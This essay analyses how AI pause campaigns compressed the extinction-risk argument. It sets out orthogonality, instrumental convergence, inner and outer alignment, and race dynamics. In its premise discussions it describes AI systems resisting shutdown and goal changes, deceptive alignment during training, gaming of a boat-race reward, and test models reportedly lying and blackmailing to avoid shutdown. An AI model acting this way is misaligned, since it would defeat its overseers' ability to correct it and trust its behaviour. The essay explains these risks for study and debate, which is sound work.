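# How AI pause activists shortened the technical case for AI extinction risk

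## The full technical argument and the groups that shortened it

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will kill every human. Philosophers and computer scientists have warned of it since the early 2000s. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation at almost every task. Their main doubt is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. They argue that if a company builds a superintelligence before anyone has solved alignment, the system could take control of the world and destroy what humans need to live. It could do this without malice if human survival got in the way of some other aim.

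The full case for AI extinction risk is set out in reports and papers for specialists. Since 2023, three campaign groups, PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI, have presented short versions of it to the public and to lawmakers in web pages, briefings and campaign statements, many of which take only minutes to read.

### Seven premises

Researchers have never settled on one canonical statement of the full case. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided it into six premises. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* casts a wider net and treats some steps of the case, such as the fact that developers do not understand their systems' inner workings, as arguments in their own right. A division into seven keeps apart the steps that activists went on to treat differently:

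1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals: a very capable system could aim at almost anything.
3. Most goals favour survival and resources.
4. Training does not reliably instil the goal that developers intend.
5. Developers cannot read a system's goals from its internals.
6. A failure may be impossible to correct.
7. Competition leaves too little time.

The reasoning behind premise 1 is largely a comparison of hardware. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern computer's clock can tick two billion times. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. *The Problem*, a public statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, also cites the record of narrower systems. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge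 of the game to surpassing every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. Carlsmith's own argument requires not superintelligence but systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power (research, strategy, persuasion), make plans in pursuit of objectives, and model the world well enough to represent how power would help those plans.

Premise 2 is a response to the hope that a very intelligent machine would also be wise or kind. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On that definition, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains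 of sand on the island of Boracay. A footnote limits the thesis to logical possibility, so premise 2 doesn't show that bad goals are likely. The footnote adds that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choice might still be hard in practice. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the idea, and *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, emphasizes that the thesis supposes only that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with stable and overriding final goals.

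Premise 3 is older. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, because doing so averts trouble that would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to file them. Bostrom uses the term instrumental convergence for the claim that very different final goals favour the same subgoals. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it places no value on existing.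 It has a reason to resist changes to the goal, because a later version of itself with a different goal would stop working towards this one. It also has a reason to acquire money, energy and computing power, because they help with nearly any goal.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim, and as one of the places where the argument's abstractions are most likely to mislead. A system that runs an electricity grid might, because of a fault in its objectives, send electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. That would be misaligned and harmful, but the system would not be trying to gain control of anything, and it would threaten no one's future. The danger comes from systems that plan, understand how gaining control would help their plans, and do not rule out plans that involve it. Getting from loss of control to death requires a further inference. MIRI argues that the air,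 water, sunlight and food people depend on consist of matter and energy that would be useful for almost any other project, and that fast-growing industrial machinery could heat or pollute the planet beyond what living things can survive.

### Outer and inner alignment

Premise 4 is the most technical of the seven. In machine learning, developers choose an objective, in effect a score, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. They do not write the system's behaviour line by line. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separated two problems that can arise. Outer alignment is choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment is ensuring that the goals a system learns match that objective.

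A school can illustrate both problems. It wants its pupils to understand mathematics, and it rewards them for exam marks. If pupils can pass by memorising old papers, the school has an outer alignment problem, because it rewards marks that pupils can earn without understanding. Now suppose that only pupils who understand the subject can pass. One girl comes top every year because she wants her father's praise. She has learned the mathematics, but her teachers can't tell from her marks whether she wants the praise or loves the subject. When she leaves home, the praise stops and she never opens a textbook again. This is an inner alignment failure, and no improvement to the exam would have prevented it.

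She has not forgotten any mathematics, either. The equivalent in AI is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. A worse case is a boy who behaves impeccably for years because he wants the school's network password and knows that staff give it only to trusted pupils. This corresponds to deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because that serves a different goal it already has.

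Both kinds of failure have occurred in small systems. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe a program meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for in-game points, which were the wrong measure, and it steered in circles collecting points without finishing. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept picking them up in places where there were no monsters.

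Hubinger and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why more training of the same sort would not expose the problem. An agent learns to navigate mazes and scores 1 whenever it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores in every training maze, so no one can tell from the scores which of the two goals the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door.

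The tale of King Midas, whose wish comes true too literally, is about outer alignment. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more fundamental difficulty because, in its view, developers are nowhere near being able to make a superintelligence carry out any wish, even a foolish one.

### Detection, correction and time

Premise 5 is that developers cannot look inside a neural network well enough to learn what it pursues, which matters if its behaviour cannot reveal this. Opacity is the difficulty of telling from a network's internals what it computes or aims at, and interpretability is the research that tries to reduce it. Carlsmith observes that engineers make bridges and aircraft safe partly because they understand the physics and design each part accordingly. Developers of neural networks choose the architecture, size and training procedure, then run experiments to find out what the resulting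 system can do. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, gives nine of its numbered points to this subject. One of them is about the temptation to use a partial solution as a training tool. If developers penalised a system whenever a detector flagged a dangerous thought, they would get fewer dangerous thoughts, but also some that the detector misses.

Premise 6 is that a superintelligence may not allow the trial and error that most engineering uses to cope with ignorance. Carlsmith compares a fallen bridge, which does limited damage and stays where it fell, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, spreads and becomes harder to contain. A capable system seeking power would resemble the virus, but it would also work against the people trying to contain it. Yudkowsky calls this problem the "first critical try". Developers can learn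 from weaker systems, but the first one able to kill everyone has to be safe already, and the earlier lessons may not carry over to it.

"None of this is about anything being impossible in principle," he writes in *AGI Ruin*. He does not claim that human science would fail if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He guesses that a textbook from a century in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Premise 6 is therefore a claim about how many attempts humanity gets, and it is compatible with the problem having a simple answer.

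Premise 7 concerns how long humanity has to find it. Race dynamics are the competitive pressures that push developers to move faster and take less care than they otherwise would. Carlsmith describes a loop in which one developer cuts safety work to gain ground, a rival accepts more risk to keep up, and the first then has reason to cut further. Yudkowsky's version does not require anyone to be reckless. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. One cautious company's refusal to build the dangerous system would then change very little.

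### What each premise contributes

Premises 2 and 3 say that a superintelligence might have an alien goal and that, if it did, it would probably have reasons to seek power. Someone who trusts developers to supply a good goal could accept both without being alarmed. Premise 4 makes the danger expected rather than merely possible, so leaving it out weakens the argument most. Premise 5 matters a great deal in practice, but the argument still works without it. Carlsmith thinks that predicting an agent much more sophisticated than oneself could remain difficult even with a good account of its mechanisms, and Yudkowsky argues that catching one system plotting would not show anybody how to build one that does not plot. Premises 6 and 7 rule out two common reassurances, that people will fix the problem after the first accident and that they will wait until they are ready.

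Proponents of the argument differ enormously on how strongly it supports the conclusion. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by this route at about 5 per cent by 2070, and raised the figure to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. By catastrophe he means the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which need not mean that everyone dies. MIRI's research leadership puts the likelihood of extinction, without an aggressive policy response, at more than 90 per cent. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as meant to show that the conclusion is plausible, not to prove it.

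Part of the spread comes from arithmetic. Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A reader who gives each of six premises 90 per cent gets 53 per cent for the whole argument, while 60 per cent each gives less than 5 per cent. Moderate doubts about each step therefore change the answer by a factor of about ten. Readers need to see the steps to apply those doubts one at a time. If they are given only the conclusion, they have to accept or reject it whole.

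### The three groups

According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI is now an international network of volunteers, coordinated by a non-profit organisation, and addresses both the public and decision-makers. It wants governments to agree on a treaty that pauses the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them provably safe and the systems are under democratic control. PauseAI's *FAQ* stresses that almost all existing AI would stay legal and that current models are not an existential threat. The group's main statement of the argument for extinction risk is *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*. Neither page is dated, and both draw heavily on the events of spring 2023, when prominent scientists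 and company heads first signed public warnings about extinction.

Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation, and by 2024 it was using roadblocks and barricades at company entrances. It addresses the general public, mainly in the United States, where it hopes to draw 3.5 per cent of the population into peaceful protest. It takes that threshold from research on how such movements succeed. It demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one human across all domains. It also wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The group's main text, *Stop AI Proposal*, is undated, but it mentions a November 2024 interview and OpenAI's o3 model, so it dates from around the end of 2024 or later.

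The two groups are easy to confuse because their names are similar, and the confusion became serious in April 2026 after an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups condemned the violence and said the suspect had never been a member. He had, however, been active on PauseAI's Discord server.

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, as a first step, and for restrictions on the capabilities that would make it possible. It writes for readers with no background and tries to turn them into a constituency that politicians will notice. In *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, it complains that most politicians are unaware of the danger and offers readers an action that takes less than two minutes. This explainer is the group's most general short version of the argument, and a much longer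 document, *The Compendium*, supports the campaign. The explainer is undated, but it quotes a description of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, so its current wording dates from then or later.

These demands imply different readings of the full case. PauseAI's "until" makes sense only if alignment can be solved but needs more time, which was Yudkowsky's position in 2022. Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban makes sense if alignment can't be solved, and the group argues that no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever.

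People who know the full argument in detail have also shortened it for outsiders. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* is a ten-point list whose author had been sending people to Yudkowsky's essay but found it relatively long and too focused on open technical problems to convey the basics. MIRI compressed its own case in *The Problem*, which still defines outer and inner alignment in plain words. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. What these writers chose to keep helps distinguish the cuts any popular version must make from those a particular campaign chose to make.

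### Kept, flattened or dropped

In this comparison, a premise counts as kept if the reason for it appears in the text, as flattened if only its conclusion appears, and as dropped if neither does. For example, PauseAI's main page says that an AI will not want anyone to turn it off, "as it could no longer achieve its goals". That clause gives the whole reason behind the survival part of premise 3, so that part counts as kept. Without the clause, it would count as flattened, and a reader could fairly suspect that the writer had assumed the machine had a human fear of death.

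Each verdict applies to a document rather than to the group that published it, because a group may explain a claim in one document and only assert it in another. A reason that readers can reach only through a link counts for the linked document. A document passes if it gives any reason, even a weak one.

Besides flattening or dropping a premise, a writer may replace it or make it stronger. The replacement is most often the authority of experts. AI Impacts lists expert opinion as an independent argument for existential risk, along with the counterargument that most of the experts have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. A page that relies on signatures may therefore persuade readers even though it flattens or drops the premise. As an example of strengthening, a page may give similar reasons for "nobody has yet found a reliable method" and "no method can exist", but only the first claim belongs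 to the full case.

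## From The Compendium to a three-paragraph campaign statement

People in and around ControlAI have published the same argument at very different lengths. The longest version is *The Compendium*, which Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi released in late 2024. ControlAI's undated web page *The Race to AGI* covers the same ground in about 700 words. The group's explainer *What is AI Extinction Risk?* had about 400 words in April 2026, excluding quotations from experts. The statement that the group asks UK parliamentarians to support has 77 words.

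### The longest version

Miotti founded ControlAI. In November 2024, Leahy, then chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, discussed *The Compendium* on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*. Leahy, Alfour and colleagues thought most of their points had already appeared elsewhere, but nobody had gathered them into one comprehensive worldview. They wrote for non-technical readers with no prior knowledge of AI, so even *The Compendium* is a shortened version of the case compared with a report like Carlsmith's. They invited people who disagreed to tell them where the argument stopped convincing them, and promised to keep revising the document.

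The summary of The Compendium starts from the pace of progress. AI companies improve their systems mainly by adding resources and do not have to wait for new insights. Because nobody has a formal theory of intelligence, The Compendium argues that the only usable guide is the record, in which AI keeps passing human benchmarks. It also argues that once a system can do every task a person can do on a computer, it can do AI research and will quickly reach superintelligence, and then a level of power best described as "god".

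The Compendium compares what follows to the Holocene extinction, the wave of species losses that humans have caused over roughly the past 12,000 years. People would be powerless while these systems reshaped the world, without malice but indifferent to what happened to anyone in it. Coexisting with such systems, it says, would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding. The Compendium suspects that there is not enough time. It thinks safety research is not on track and existing governance cannot stop the race, partly because the companies in the race have co-opted much of the work on both. The summary closes by blaming the race on the belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain extreme power, and by calling for people to oppose that belief and build stronger global governance.

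Between superintelligence and extinction, this chain relies on power where the full case relies on goals. A reader learns that the systems would be strong enough to reshape the world and would not care about people, but not why reshaping it would serve their goals. *The Compendium* also blames "ideologically motivated individuals", which the full case does not need to do, because the race Carlsmith describes could trap ordinary developers. The podcast had a similar balance. The Future of Life Institute's timestamps put the companies' motives at 15 minutes, the way developers make AI at 31, and superintelligence at 83. The prologue of *The Compendium* is more adversarial than the rest. Leahy and his colleagues said they chose this tone deliberately and were waiting to learn whether it put readers off.

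In places, the full text of The Compendium goes further than the summary. It argues that people would be powerless because powerful entities control weaker ones, and the weaker can fight back only when the gap is not too large. It illustrates this with chess ratings, saying that an average player rated 1200 has odds of one to a million against a grandmaster rated 2500, and essentially no chance against the best programs, rated about 3600. The standard rating formula gives the average player a better chance against the grandmaster, about one point in every 1,800 games. The exact figure doesn't matter to the argument, which depends on whether a struggle for control of the world is enough like chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

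Arthur Frost, a writer at the animation channel Rational Animations, also worked with Miotti to turn the key points of *The Compendium* into a video script. The channel's *What if AI just keeps getting smarter* follows a timeline from today's chatbots to an AI far smarter than all of humanity combined. Like the summary, it makes its case by tracing AI's growing capability.

### Two web pages

*The Race to AGI* follows the summary almost point for point, including the claim that resources, not insights, limit progress. It also gives some reasons that the summary lacks. ControlAI observes that humanity has made itself more intelligent through tools, groups and methods, and that AI developers already use all three. It adds that software is cheaper and more efficient than brains, so an AGI working on its own intelligence would improve much faster than a person could.

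The reply to sceptics in that passage is weaker than it looks. Sceptics say that some components of intelligence cannot be automated, and ControlAI replies that no scientific theory of intelligence supports them. It concludes that "we should assume the trend towards smarter AIs will continue". But if there is no such theory, the trend has no theoretical support either. The conclusion rests on the record of past progress, and a sceptic may fairly ask how far that record can be extrapolated.

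The account of alignment is more detailed than anything in the summary. ControlAI calls alignment a harder version of the struggle to make companies and governments serve what citizens care about. To solve it, researchers would need to find out what people value, reconcile conflicting values, and predict the side effects of acting on them. ControlAI thinks this would take decades and trillions of dollars, but it counts only a handful of people and a couple of hundred million dollars devoted to the problem. Like the Midas tale, these reasons all concern outer alignment rather than inner alignment.

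ControlAI uses an analogy to construction to explain the step to extinction. Contractors building a house kill ants without meaning them any harm, and ControlAI claims that godlike AIs pursuing their own goals would "by default" wipe out humanity in the same way. The analogy makes indifference easy to understand, but it doesn't explain why so many different goals would lead AIs to do something that kills everyone. ControlAI uses "by default" in place of that explanation.

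The two texts also differ in certainty. The summary states that superintelligent systems "pose an extinction risk" and uses the word "suspect" for the claim that time is too short. The web page states that humanity is not on track to solve alignment, "and thus godlike-AI would cause human extinction". This inference leaves out every doubt to which Carlsmith assigned a probability, and the page doesn't suggest that a careful person could think extinction unlikely.

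In the explainer, ControlAI restored the hedges but attributed them to leading experts, who warn that humanity "may" lose control and that superintelligent AIs "could" wipe it out. ControlAI left out the contractor and the ants, the discussion of human values, and the word "alignment". Under the heading "Why can't we control AI?", it writes that developers grow AI systems rather than program them, that there is no reliable way to set their goals precisely, and that AIs in tests have already lied and blackmailed to avoid shutdown. The explainer cites the growing of AI systems as the reason engineers cannot control them, while *The Race to AGI* cited it as the reason engineers do not understand them.

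In the explainer, ControlAI also concedes that current systems are not powerful or autonomous enough to cause catastrophic harm, and says the danger will grow with their capability. *The Race to AGI* does not include this concession, which is an accurate part of the full case and anticipates the objection that chatbots have not killed anybody. The obvious question, "How can AI lead to human extinction?", comes much later, at the top of a list of common questions below the call to action.

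ControlAI's public campaign opens with an even shorter page. In the January 2026 version, ControlAI asks what experts are warning about and answers with the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of them signed in 2023. It then attributes the risk to superintelligence, which would be more powerful than any person, company or nation, and calls for a worldwide effort to prevent it. ControlAI's own text does not explain why a powerful system would be hostile or careless, but parts of an explanation appear in endorsements further down the page. The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes that a superintelligence would set its own goals and might deceive people to achieve them, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that developers do not understand what they are building.

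### The statement

*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* includes the full UK campaign statement, which has four sentences in three short paragraphs. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI who has led most of its parliamentary briefings, wrote the article about her meetings up to February 2026.

The campaign statement opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of the biggest AI firms have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". ControlAI left out the part of the 2023 original that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The middle paragraph distinguishes superintelligent AI from specialised systems, such as those used in science and medicine, which it credits with boosting growth, innovation and public services. Only one sentence describes a danger in the signatories'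 own voice: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The last paragraph calls on the UK to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

Extinction therefore appears only once, in a report of other people's opinion. That report is true whatever one thinks of AI, because the experts did sign. A parliamentarian could sign the sentence while believing that all of them were mistaken, though that would be odd. Signing does commit her to the claim about national security, but the statement doesn't explain how superintelligence would compromise it. The system might escape control, a hostile state might get it first, or terrorists might misuse it. Any of these would compromise national security, but the full case is about only the first.

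In his statement of support on ControlAI's campaign page, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, comments on how new technologies reshape the balance of power. He lists "unsafe development, deployment, or misuse" as the dangers and insists that control must come first. Misuse is a serious worry, and somebody moved mainly by it might be satisfied with better security at AI companies, but the full case implies that a superintelligence would be dangerous even in responsible hands.

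The request is also milder than ControlAI's own position, since the statement asks only for regulation and the group wants superintelligence prohibited. García Martínez says the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition first, and that she could then talk to parliamentarians directly about prohibition as they came to understand the issue.

### Premise by premise

The table applies the three verdicts to each text. The verdicts for *The Compendium* cover only its own summary, so the full document may include what is missing in that column. The verdicts for the explainer cover its main text but not its answers to common questions.

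| Premise | *Compendium* summary (2024) | *The Race to AGI* (undated) | Explainer (April 2026) | UK statement (as printed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is feasible | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 2. Intelligence does not fix goals | Flattened | Flattened | Dropped | Dropped |
| 3. Most goals favour survival and resources | Flattened | Flattened | Flattened | Dropped |
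| 4. Training does not reliably instil the intended goal | Flattened | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 5. Developers cannot read a system's goals from its internals | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| 6. A failure may be impossible to correct | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| 7. Competition leaves too little time | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |

Several of these are close calls. For premise 3, the ants and the Holocene extinction could count as weak reasons. They are marked as flattened because both show what happens to the weaker party once the stronger one starts building, but not why a machine with an arbitrary goal would build. The explainer mentions AIs that resist shutdown, which is an example of the premise but not a reason for it. For premise 4, *The Race to AGI* keeps the difficulty of deciding what people value, while the explainer keeps only the contrast between growing a system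 and programming it. Premise 6 counts as kept wherever a text points to the gap in power between people and machines. None of the four texts includes Yudkowsky's point that developers cannot rehearse the first critical try.

The statement's column is the simplest. The statement omits even premise 1, because "would compromise" is conditional and commits nobody to a view on whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive. It relies on the authority of experts instead.

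Lack of space doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. If ControlAI had cut only for length, the verdicts would get steadily worse from left to right, and the longer texts would at least give reasons for the two premises about goals. Those reasons are missing from every column, though *The Race to AGI* spends more words on the conduct and motives of AI companies than it would need to give both. PauseAI gave the reason for the survival half of premise 3 in a single clause. ControlAI was leaving the goals unexplained well before anyone had to fit the argument into 77 words.

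### ControlAI's reasons for simplifying

In an earlier article, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for basic tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency matters, and some members of the House of Lords have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and not very good ones. People in that position won't read a paper on learned optimisation, and she doesn't expect them to.

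She therefore warns that "AGI", "machine learning", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" are likely to confuse, and recommends plainly describing what each term refers to instead. By that standard, *The Race to AGI* is a poor text for lawmakers, since it contains "AGI", "ASI" and "FUD" (short for fear, uncertainty and doubt). The main text of the explainer avoids all three, which improves it without weakening the argument. But when ControlAI dropped the word "alignment", it also removed most of the explanation.

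García Martínez also wants lawmakers to be able to repeat the argument. Constituents, colleagues and journalists will ask a politician why they support a campaign, and she points out that "It was a compelling pitch from nice people" is not an adequate reply. She thinks a dense technical pitch can persuade someone in the room but soon be forgotten, and that politicians are reluctant to speak about something they can't easily recall. So she looks for memorable lines, such as "AI is grown, not built", which she takes from *The Compendium*.

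These two pieces of advice conflict. To support the point about background, García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that explainers tend to take one step back when they need to take two or more, and that a clear argument starts from what the audience already accepts and lays out a path from there. Following this advice means adding steps, since a listener who has never thought about machine goals needs more explanation of premises 2 and 3 than a computer scientist does. But the argument also has to be easy to repeat, which is a reason to remove steps, and that reason prevailed in the written texts.

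Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, which left more room for both, and García Martínez reports explaining things there that appear nowhere in the statement. For example, some parliamentarians assume that a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She tells them that it need only infer, correctly, that the developers' intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. This is a compact version of the reasoning behind deceptive alignment, and a better one than any of the four written texts contains. The signatories may therefore have heard a mechanism that the statement omits. Their signatures show only that they agreed to the wording and are poor evidence of what they understood, although García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a lawmaker understands the issue and cares about it.

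García Martínez attributes the extinction claim to experts for a practical reason. If she says herself that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener asks "How so?", and she doubts that an adviser from a campaign group has the standing to answer convincingly on her own. The seven premises are meant to answer that question. In meetings, ControlAI does try to answer it once the experts' names have secured the listener's attention, but someone who encounters the statement elsewhere gets the names without the explanation.

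ControlAI shortened its case but kept the word "extinction", even though staffers and MPs who were first shown the statement said nobody would sign anything containing it. García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed. She says she will change a peripheral point on thin evidence but wants far more before she gives up a core message. She compares policy campaigning to construction, where one should protect whatever holds the building up and not lose the permit over a windowsill. In practice, ControlAI treated the word "extinction" as core and the explanation of how extinction would happen as something that could wait.

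She also tells campaigners, as a rule about honesty rather than memorable wording, not to make arguments that others can't repeat. An advocate who says one thing to Conservatives and another to Labour will be found out when the two compare notes, so every argument has to be one the advocate could make to both. A fixed text with few claims makes that easier because it leaves out subjects, such as instrumental convergence, on which the group might contradict itself.

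Lawmakers also needed to know what they could do, which the full case doesn't cover. Halfway through one explanation, a parliamentarian stopped García Martínez to ask what to do about it, and pointed out that a person could go home very aware and still not know. García Martínez has since introduced the practical request earlier. The statement's whole last paragraph is such a request, for something a British politician can demand without settling any question about machine goals.

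She also gives a separate argument for that request, in numbered steps, in the 2025 article. She argues that AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, that those sectors must meet strict safety standards, and that AI should therefore meet them too. An engineer has to prove that a bridge can bear several times its expected load before anyone drives over it, and a drug company has to complete its trials before it sells the drug. García Martínez notes that a critic would have to attack the standards themselves or deny that AI is like bridges and drugs. The argument is short, valid and easy to repeat, and it places the burden of proof on the developer. It doesn't need any of premises 2 to 7, so someone could accept it and sign the statement without having an opinion on whether a superintelligence would want to kill anybody.

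## Orthogonality and instrumental convergence in the activists' words

PauseAI explains more of the theory than ControlAI does in its campaign statement. In the February 2026 version of its main page, *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, PauseAI presents both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence in about 200 words under the heading "Why most goals are bad news for humans", though it names only instrumental convergence.

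### Possible goals and likely goals

Bostrom writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To show how wide the range of possible minds is, Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different by human standards but are very similar compared with all the minds that could exist.

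The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't predict which ones companies will build. Similarly, a book could contain any sequence of letters, but nobody expects a new book to be gibberish, because authors choose the letters. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can reliably install a goal, it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Even if nobody knows its final goal, some of its subgoals are still predictable.

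PauseAI writes that "An AI could have any goal, depending on how it's trained and prompted", and gives calculating pi, curing cancer and self-improvement as examples. Readers can easily take "could" as a forecast that, for all anyone knows, the next system may want anything. PauseAI encourages that reading by adding that "we cannot tell what a superintelligence will want to achieve". That may be true, but it is a claim about training and what developers know, so the mere possibility of a brilliant sand-counter does not support it. It needs support from premise 4.

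PauseAI never mentions the hope that a very intelligent machine would also be kind, although its definition of intelligence provides an answer. Earlier on the page, it defines intelligence as "how good something is at achieving its goals", which is close to Bostrom's definition and means that a highly intelligent system can have a terrible goal. PauseAI doesn't make this connection, so premise 2 only just counts as flattened on this page.

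PauseAI comes closest to giving a reason in an anecdote about ChaosGPT, an agent built on GPT-4 that someone instructed to destroy humanity. The agent searched the internet for the most destructive weapon, found a 50-megaton Soviet bomb and tweeted about it. PauseAI says the agent made little progress because "it wasn't that smart", which implies that a smarter system would have kept the same goal and done better. But the goal came from a person, so the story is at least as much about misuse. A smarter model might also refuse the instruction.

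Even a short text can distinguish possible goals from likely ones. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in two sentences in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book. They write that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal and, separately, that in practice current methods can produce an enormous variety of goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape.

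The slide from one claim to the other predates PauseAI. In a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that Bostrom's 2014 book treats the two theses as reasons to regard existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Bostrom's 2012 paper does contain a claim that could connect them. He thought it would be easier to build an AI that counts sand or calculates pi than one with human-like values. He wrote that before companies trained models on huge quantities of human writing. Such models can describe human values fluently, but this doesn't establish whether they have those values.

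### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how the thesis is combined with the rest of the argument. They grant that a superintelligence could escape human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but they argue that these two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. The claim about control concerns what they call general intelligence, which is like a person's but far more capable and includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. The claim about goals concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. An argument that changes the meaning of its main term is invalid, and they think that keeping the meaning fixed would make one of the claims false.

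People sometimes revise their goals after reflection. Someone raised to count sand, for example, could come to see it as a waste of their life. If both claims are about general intelligence, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that surpasses people at every kind of thinking couldn't do the same.

Now suppose both claims are about instrumental intelligence. A chess program looks for good moves but knows nothing beyond the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to notice that it runs on electricity, that people control the supply, and that it would win more games if they didn't. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to think that far beyond the board could also ask whether chess matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that understands it can't win if someone switches it off, and considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. The standard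 argument requires that this program be unable to conclude that some things matter more than Go, and Müller and Cannon find that limit arbitrary.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. The Go program can consider any thought that a person can, including that killing everyone would be bad, but it need not accept that thought. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that conclusion is false. Similarly, if the Go program takes "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins", and killing everyone would not change its number of wins, it will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad.

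Häggström says much the same about reflection. An AI that maximises paperclips might wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. He allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI takes up ecosystem preservation, and promises a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

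Häggström also concedes that most of his argument fails if three things are true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he admits that by assuming stable final goals he partly assumes it is false. Even if it is true, people might not be safe, because, as Müller and Cannon acknowledge, a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome.

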